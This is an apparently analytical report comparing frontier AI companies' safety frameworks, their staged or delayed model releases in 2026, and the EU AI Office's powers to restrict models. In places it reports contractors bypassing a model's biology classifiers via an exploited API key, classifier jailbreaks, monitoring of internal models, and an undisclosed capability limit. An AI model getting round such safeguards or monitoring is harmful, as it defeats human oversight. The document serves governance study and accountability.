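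A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost no more than five times as high. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Twice the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year:

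3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power after one year

9 × 9 = 81 times after two years

The threshold would then correspond to an 81-fold gain in a single year, so an 18-fold gain would fall far short, even though 18 is twice 9.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and has revised its definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasons that other factors might keep cancelling out the speed-up, so there would be no runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but the revision makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made the change when its models were already close to it.

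How close a model is to a threshold is a matter of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July, with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction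 of the company's research.

Under the old policy, Anthropic could not deploy a model that crossed a threshold until it had the matching safeguards. Under the new one, it mainly has to carry out its own plans for this level, such as keeping logs of all its critical AI development work, and get outside review of certain risk reports. It has to delay a model only if one of the two situations also applies. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

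Anthropic nonetheless delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. They are evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But the people who chose to pause can also choose to resume, and the policy gives outsiders no test for whether they resumed too early.

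### Who decides at Anthropic, and about which models

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a risk report only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk. This check is useful because that claim is the easiest to abuse. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain in such a report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

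Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. The policy requires Anthropic to describe its safeguards and discuss how effective they are, but it doesn't specify how well a new safeguard must perform before launch. Before the rewrite, the policy required a model for general access to pass intensive red-teaming.

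Anthropic reviews models before it starts using them internally, as its *Risk Report* (2026) describes, but its scaling policy doesn't make internal use depend on an acceptable result. Once Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Under Amodei's new experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable.

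### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) still makes deployment and development conditional on safeguards. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

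A Critical rating therefore stops work only until the standard exists. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model required stronger safeguards but did not treat the rating as a bar to release.

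OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework also covers important new agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and deployment changes that make the earlier reports no longer applicable.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new version's attention to misalignment during internal use, which the previous version barely mentioned. But it objects that the framework generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism of the text seems largely right, because the effect of a rule that risks be "sufficiently" minimised depends almost entirely on who decides what is sufficient.

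It is less clear who does that work now. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical level, and was adding monitoring that uses about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

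OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the best-known clause about competitors. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

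OpenAI's clause relaxes a requirement that otherwise applies, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if competitors are careful or far behind. The effect is similar, because one careless competitor can loosen either company's rule. OpenAI's wording has the advantage that the company must admit publicly when it uses the clause, while Anthropic has no exception to announce if its commitments never applied.

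The argument for such clauses, as for open-weight release, is that a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But this holds only if the competitor's model is as easy to get and stays available. If the competitor withdrew its model after a week, the clause would have justified a release that does add risk. A company should therefore reassess its decision whenever the competitor's model changes, but neither policy explicitly requires this.

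### Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case when a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. The company may not launch the model externally until one of its governance bodies finds the safety case adequate. The same version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical capability levels for AI research. Google DeepMind has also written that whether it adopts its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

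Meta's 2025 framework came closest to requiring an absolute stop. Meta would not release a high-risk model, and would stop developing a critical-risk one, unless it could reduce the risk to a lower class. But a model counted as critical-risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome that Meta had defined in advance. If a competitor's model could enable the same outcome, Meta's might not do so uniquely, so the definition could work as an implicit competitor clause.

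Amazon's 2025 framework has a conditional rule: the company will not deploy a model above its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

xAI, in its framework of August 2025, set a limit on how the protected model behaves instead of on what it can do. For dangerous biological and chemical requests, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20. This is measurable, which few company criteria are, but it is lenient. At a rate just under the limit, somebody who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. It also takes no account of how dangerous the answers are, so the same limit would apply to a far more capable model.

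The table compares the three most detailed policies with the Code.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | Crossing the AI research threshold, but only with a clear lead or if all competitors are careful | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Any systemic risk that is not acceptable |
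| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days for riskier models | Covers important new agents, and development at the Critical level | Covers large-scale use at the AI research levels | Covered |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | A company governance body | The provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
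| Safeguards tested before release | Effectiveness discussed in reports, with no fixed pass mark | Internal group reviews a safeguards report | As part of the safety case | Required, normally with outside evaluators |
| Assessment repeated | Every 3–6 months, and for significantly more capable models | After significant changes | Safety case updated after release | After material changes, and usually every 6 months for the most capable models |
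| Can a competitor's conduct relax the rule? | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Possibly | No explicit clause |

### The policies against the Code

The main difference is that Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if risks are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic signed the Code, so rewriting its own policy in February did not release it from that duty in the EU. If it judged a model's risks unacceptable, it could not supply the model there just because OpenAI had a similar one. Its own policy might still allow it to release the model elsewhere.

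The policies also cover fewer risks than the Code. Anthropic's scaling policy has no separate threshold for offensive cyber capability or harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track manipulation. Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits to the world when it explains its decisions, but Measure 4.1 seems to rule this out.

Both companies deal with this by writing a second document for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to cover the Code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, and risk tiers for all four of the Code's risks. The compliance document is therefore the better starting point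 for judging whether a European release was proper, because the better-known policy may be more permissive or may not mention the risk in question.

Having two documents makes it harder to tell which rule the company followed. METR has published a sample framework that marks which parts come from the Code. If companies marked their own policies this way, readers could see which promises a company owes the AI Office and which it could drop on its own.

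### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of what the companies have promised. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each of the 780 scores comes with the quotations behind it, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

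Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

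Companies have the least excuse for low scores in governance, where they could copy established practices from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. They have more excuse in risk analysis, where even the best existing practices combined earn only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves are immature.

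Most companies' policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it isn't clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. An outsider who reads such a policy can't predict whether the company would release a given model, or show afterwards that it should have held the model back.

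The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment more than how good it is. Two careful graders could also disagree about how far a vague sentence meets a criterion. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced, so it isn't a grade for the current one.

The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its policy or takes precautions it never promised, such as thorough testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy could receive credit for a commitment to pause that the company dropped a few months later. The pause Anthropic announced in November 2026 would receive no credit because no document required it.

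## How companies have staged and delayed releases

AI companies held models back before any of them had a safety framework. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had also published reports on misuse and had found no strong evidence of any. People could download each version, so OpenAI could not have taken any of them back. It added no safeguards to the model between stages. The AI researcher David Bau (2026) recalls wondering whether withholding the model was meaningful at all.

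### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted the software industry to have time to prepare. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

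Only invited organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists twelve founding members, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, says about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure also had access. Amazon's cloud business offered the model to organisations on an approved list, starting with companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page on this class of models.

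WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available." The company therefore set no condition for releasing the model to everyone. Its eventual goal was for users to be able to deploy models of the same class safely and at scale, so Anthropic was waiting for safeguards that it could use with a later model.

When the restriction began, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a developer's public account of how it tested a model and what it found. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on the market. Outsiders could therefore read the case for holding the model back while it was still restricted.

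The restriction failed at least once. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's parameters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors worked for suppliers, so checking customers' identities would not have stopped them. A provider that relies on an access limit needs to test every route to the model, including those its own contractors use.

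### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. It offered one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. According to Anthropic's page, the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

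Fable 5's classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, according to Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. The distillation filter also protects Anthropic from competitors, so it was not purely a safety measure.

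Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He may have been counting from when the model was ready inside the company, before the announcement, but outsiders can confirm only the nine weeks.

Anthropic published a comparison of the two versions at launch, discussed earlier under Measure 7.3 of the Code, but it did not tell users that Fable 5 also had restrictions on its use for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it walked the policy back a day after launch. Independent testers may also mistake a hidden limit for a lack of ability. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety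 fables* argues that a single misplaced element like this can be damning for an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

Access to the less restricted version has grown, apart from an interruption in June when the US government stepped in. About fifty organisations were invited at first, and security teams and life scientists can now apply through dedicated programmes. Anthropic still vets them, and by default it keeps the data from their use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

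The programmes also cover models below the Mythos class. The scores on Anthropic's page suggest why. The page reports results for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, next to those of Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattack scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% |
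| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% |

Opus 5.5 is ahead on all three. One of Anthropic's lesser models now has an ability that the company had reserved for vetted users, and safeguards keep its other customers from using it. Anthropic therefore now restricts particular uses rather than particular models. This lets far more people benefit from the models, but it makes the company more dependent on its classifiers with each generation, because a jailbreak exposes greater abilities than before.

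### Gemini 4 Argon

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, on 30 September but withheld it from the public for the time being. Google's reasoning was close to Anthropic's. The company had recently launched the Fairwind Program, which serves a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The programme gives defenders early access to advanced models because the abilities that help people fix flaws are a threat in the wrong hands, as Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains.

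Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a very small group of testers working on cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the company would widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paid API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that the company had given no date for a general launch. Google's own announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon".

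Thirteen days later, on 13 October, a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In Google's consumer products, access went to subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026).

Those 13 days contain about nine working days, whereas the Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 for most model evaluations. If Google had found a serious problem in late September, it would have had less than half that time to build a safeguard and test the model again. More likely, it had finished most of its testing before the announcement and used the interval for a final check, perhaps with help from the first testers, which would be a reasonable way to stage a release. But it is unclear whether Google published a new assessment when it widened access, and "robust enough" has no fixed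 meaning unless the company says what it measured. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google widened access to Argon because of a test result or because it had already planned the date.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced several delays in one essay, and press reports mixed them up. The much-quoted six weeks apply to training. They do not apply to a release, and weak classifiers were not the reason for them. There were three separate steps:

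- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".
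- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph about training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage containing the other two steps, but describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. The pause on releases has no announced length and lasts until the classifiers are good enough.

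Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead.

The pause covers only new models, so Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale. The classifiers that protect Fable 5.2 are presumably similar to the ones Anthropic now finds inadequate, but a classifier can be good enough for one model and too weak for a more dangerous one. Anthropic's position is coherent as long as it has measured the classifiers against both models. But Johnson quotes Amodei identifying the standard only as the one that more capable models require, so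 outsiders will have nothing to check the classifiers against in January.

In August, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It was not slowing its AI development more broadly. By November, it was delaying training and internal use as well as release, the three activities that Measure 4.2 of the Code covers.

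### How the cases compare with the Code

The table shows how much of each step in the Code's sequence is visible to someone outside the company.

| Case | Restriction | New safeguard | Second assessment | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Visible | None added to the model | Published reports on misuse | After nine months |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Visible, though contractors got past it | Mostly visible, but one limit was covert at first | Published comparison of the two versions | After nine weeks, with a newer model |
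| Gemini 4 Argon | Visible | Unclear | Unclear | After 13 days |
| Anthropic's next models (November 2026) | Pause on releases visible, limits on training and internal use reported by Anthropic | Classifiers and internal controls in progress | Still to come | None yet |

Anthropic's move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 is the only case in which outsiders can see part of each of the four steps. Even then, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted and released a successor with classifiers as safeguards, rather than fixing and retesting the model it had held back. The Code allows this, but the successor needed its own full assessment because it was newer and more capable.

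A published second assessment is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies usually release it on the day of the launch. By the time an outside expert finds a mistake in it, the public already has the model. Mythos Preview's system card was more useful because it came out nine weeks before the public had any model of that class, which gave outside experts time to find mistakes first.

Published assessments can also be wrong about basic facts. In the report where it disclosed the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors while its bioweapons filters were off, and it corrected an earlier safety report. The company had apparently believed the filters were running. If Anthropic's own staff could miss this, readers of the earlier report could not have noticed it. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction,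 but the episode is a good reason not to treat a system card as proof that the safeguards it describes are switched on.

Outsiders must rely almost entirely on a company's own account of its decision. They can see that Anthropic and Google widened access, but not what result would have stopped either company from doing so. A company could make its decision much easier to judge by publishing the test that the model or its safeguards failed, the result needed to pass, the new result, and the date it decided to proceed. For a cyber classifier, the company could leave out the details of successful attacks and still report how many hours of skilled work it took to find them.

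Independent evaluators with access inside the company can fill part of the gap. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They may be able to confirm that training did not begin in November, or that staff had only limited use of the restricted model. Their value to the public depends on whether they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval.

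The AI Office may know more than the public. If any of the Glasswing partners or Argon's first testers were customers in the EU, the Office should have received at least an interim Model Report at that stage. Mythos Preview seems likely to have had EU customers, since the Glasswing partners were in more than fifteen countries.

### Marketing and scarce computing capacity

Many people suspect that limited releases serve the company more than the public, since declaring a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bau, who describes himself as a big believer in the company's approach, compared the hold with GPT-2's and raised the possibility that it was "security theatre". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* mentions one analysis's claim that the Mythos warning was meant to raise Anthropic's valuation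 before the company went public, though the newsletter itself does not attribute a motive.

The suspicion gained some support in November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delays, while it faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, after dipping below the offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, citing Reuters), so the announcement does not seem to have hurt the company much with investors. But one morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence of why the price moved, and we can't infer from it why Anthropic made the decision.

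Amodei's account of how responsible practices spread makes the motive even harder to identify. Amodei writes that people have joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that other companies become more interested in a practice once they lose candidates over it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, restraint spreads because it benefits the company that exercises it. If that is the strategy, evidence that a delay helped Anthropic's reputation fits both a sincere decision and a cynical one.

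The more useful questions are whether the danger was real and whether the company gave anything up. There is decent evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and have the experts to notice an empty claim, were among the first partners and did not publicly dispute the danger. This is not conclusive, because they also benefited from getting the model early. The reported software flaws are stronger evidence, because the makers of the affected software could check them. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of public sales of its best model, although its partners paid $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7.

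The case for a marketing motive is stronger for Argon. Shao (2026) reported in Fortune in early September that Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship model before the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within days of the announcement. By announcing Argon to the public while giving it only to a few testers, Google could publish competitive benchmark scores two weeks before customers could check them. Google also advertised the model for cyber defence while treating it as dangerous in that same field. This doesn't show that the safety concern was false, but a company in Google's position would have had a reason to announce early even without a safety concern.

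Scarce computing capacity is another possible explanation. Large models are expensive to run, and a company without enough servers might prefer to describe a limited release as a precaution. The high price of Mythos Preview, the small number of partners and its availability in a single Amazon region are consistent with either a shortage or a cautious trial. There is no direct evidence of how much capacity Anthropic had in April.

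A capacity shortage may have lengthened the original hold, but it cannot explain why Anthropic still checks what work Mythos customers do. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run, apart from the classifiers. Yet since June, Anthropic has sold Fable to anybody and required vetting for Mythos. The vetting has remained even though the price has fallen to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about two-thirds less than the partners paid in the spring.

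A company worried about misuse should choose its first users by who they are and what they will do with the model, while a company short of servers can choose them by what they pay. Google used the first method for Argon's testers and the second for almost everyone after them. Because a subscription reveals very little about a person's intentions, limiting the launch to paying customers mainly kept the number of users down, and Argon's safeguards had to be good enough for the general public by 13 October.

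## When governments order a model restricted

A government can restrict a model that its developer considers fit for release. The European Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, but by early December it had only asked questions in its best-known cases. The United States has no comparable statute, yet in June it made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release.

### What the AI Office receives and when

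EU law does not require a provider to wait for approval before releasing a model. A provider that judges its model's risks acceptable can launch on the day it sends its reasons to the AI Office, so the Office usually reviews a model after launch. How quickly the Office can react depends on what it receives. The table shows what the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send.

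| Document | When the AI Office must have it |
|---|---|
| Model Report | By the time the model is placed on the market, or up to 15 business days later |
| Interim Model Report | Without delay, if the full report will be late |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the signatory's approval, with the same possible delay |
| First report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the signatory learns that its model was involved |
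| Further reports on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of the incident being resolved |

The delay, which depends on the signatory's good faith, applies only to delivering the report. The assessment itself must be finished before launch.

Suppose a signatory launches a model on Monday 11 January 2027 and uses the whole delay. The AI Office gets an interim report straight away, with the signatory's justification for proceeding and any information on how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The full test results and the outside evaluators' reports can arrive as late as 1 February, so the Office may have the company's conclusion for three weeks without the evidence for it.

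This delay is tolerable for a hosted model, because the provider can still shut off access if the evidence turns out to be weak. It makes little sense for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could have downloaded it by then. The Code does not rule out the delay for open-weight models, but the AI Office could reasonably ask why a provider acting in good faith needs it.

Signatories must send the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. An American company might therefore have to leave out results from classified government tests.

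Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. A reasonable suspicion that the signatory's model was involved is enough to require a report. The first report must set out what the signatory has done or intends to do in response, which gives the AI Office an early chance to ask whether the model should stay on the market.

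The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### The Commission's powers, from questions to recall

The mildest power is to ask for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may demand the documents a provider is already required to draw up, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

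If an AI Office reviewer doubts a claim in a Model Report that a classifier stops 99.5% of attacks, the Office can ask for the attacks, the scoring method, and the results of earlier rounds that the classifier failed. Signatories should already have most of this, because the Code requires them to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and to keep track of their key decisions.

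If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It may also test a model without requesting information first to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, lets the Commission demand access to the model's parameters and the servers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose limits that materially interfere with the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, which keeps the provider from training its classifier on the Office's attacks.

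The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and must take into account any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Applying this rule strictly could exclude many of the best testers, because companies hire them to attack models before launch. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, already considered the pool of qualified independent evaluators very thin.

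If the Office's own tests show that the classifier stops only 90% of attacks, the Commission can move to the European Commission's *Article 93*. This allows it, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- comply with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives (Articles 53 and 54);
- add safeguards, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
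- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

"Request" sounds optional, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but the text sets no such condition for a recall. On a literal reading, the Commission could demand a recall on less evidence than it needs to demand a better classifier. A court would probably reject this in most cases, because a recall isn't necessary if a better classifier would solve the problem. But the wording could help the Commission in an emergency, when there is no time for a full evaluation.

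### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office can choose to start a structured dialogue with the provider before it asks for information, access or measures. During a dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to add safeguards. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

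This is the best place in the Act to require a second assessment. Article 93 doesn't specify how a provider gets a restriction lifted or who must test the new safeguard, but a commitment can specify both. For example, the provider with the weak classifier could promise to serve only vetted customers until independent testers have attacked a new version for 200 hours without finding a jailbreak that works on most requests. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would settle the case without showing that the risk had fallen. Christoph warns that vague assurances in the first dialogues would teach providers that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

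The Commission may close proceedings after a provider commits to measures that address the risk. It can reopen them if the provider breaks that commitment, the measures do not work, the provider's information was misleading, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

### Fines, hearings and urgent orders

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring requests to take measures. The consolidated text of July 2026 has no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

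When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the provider made in a dialogue or under the Code. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider gets at least 21 days and 50 pages for its reply, and can see the documents behind the findings. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a provider can be fined for a bad release decision long after the model is off the market.

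The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Under EU law, challenging a decision does not automatically suspend it, although a provider can ask the Court for a suspension. A provider that disputes a restriction should therefore expect to keep its model off the market during the case.

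All of this is slow compared with a model launch, so the procedural rules include a faster route, which is the closest thing in EU law to a government hold. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It may do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act.

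The Commission can use this power only when a provider appears to have broken the law. A successful jailbreak does not by itself show that, particularly if the provider assumed in its Model Report that attackers would sometimes succeed and explained how it would respond. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider had never tested the safeguard, or had kept serving the model after its own justification for doing so no longer held.

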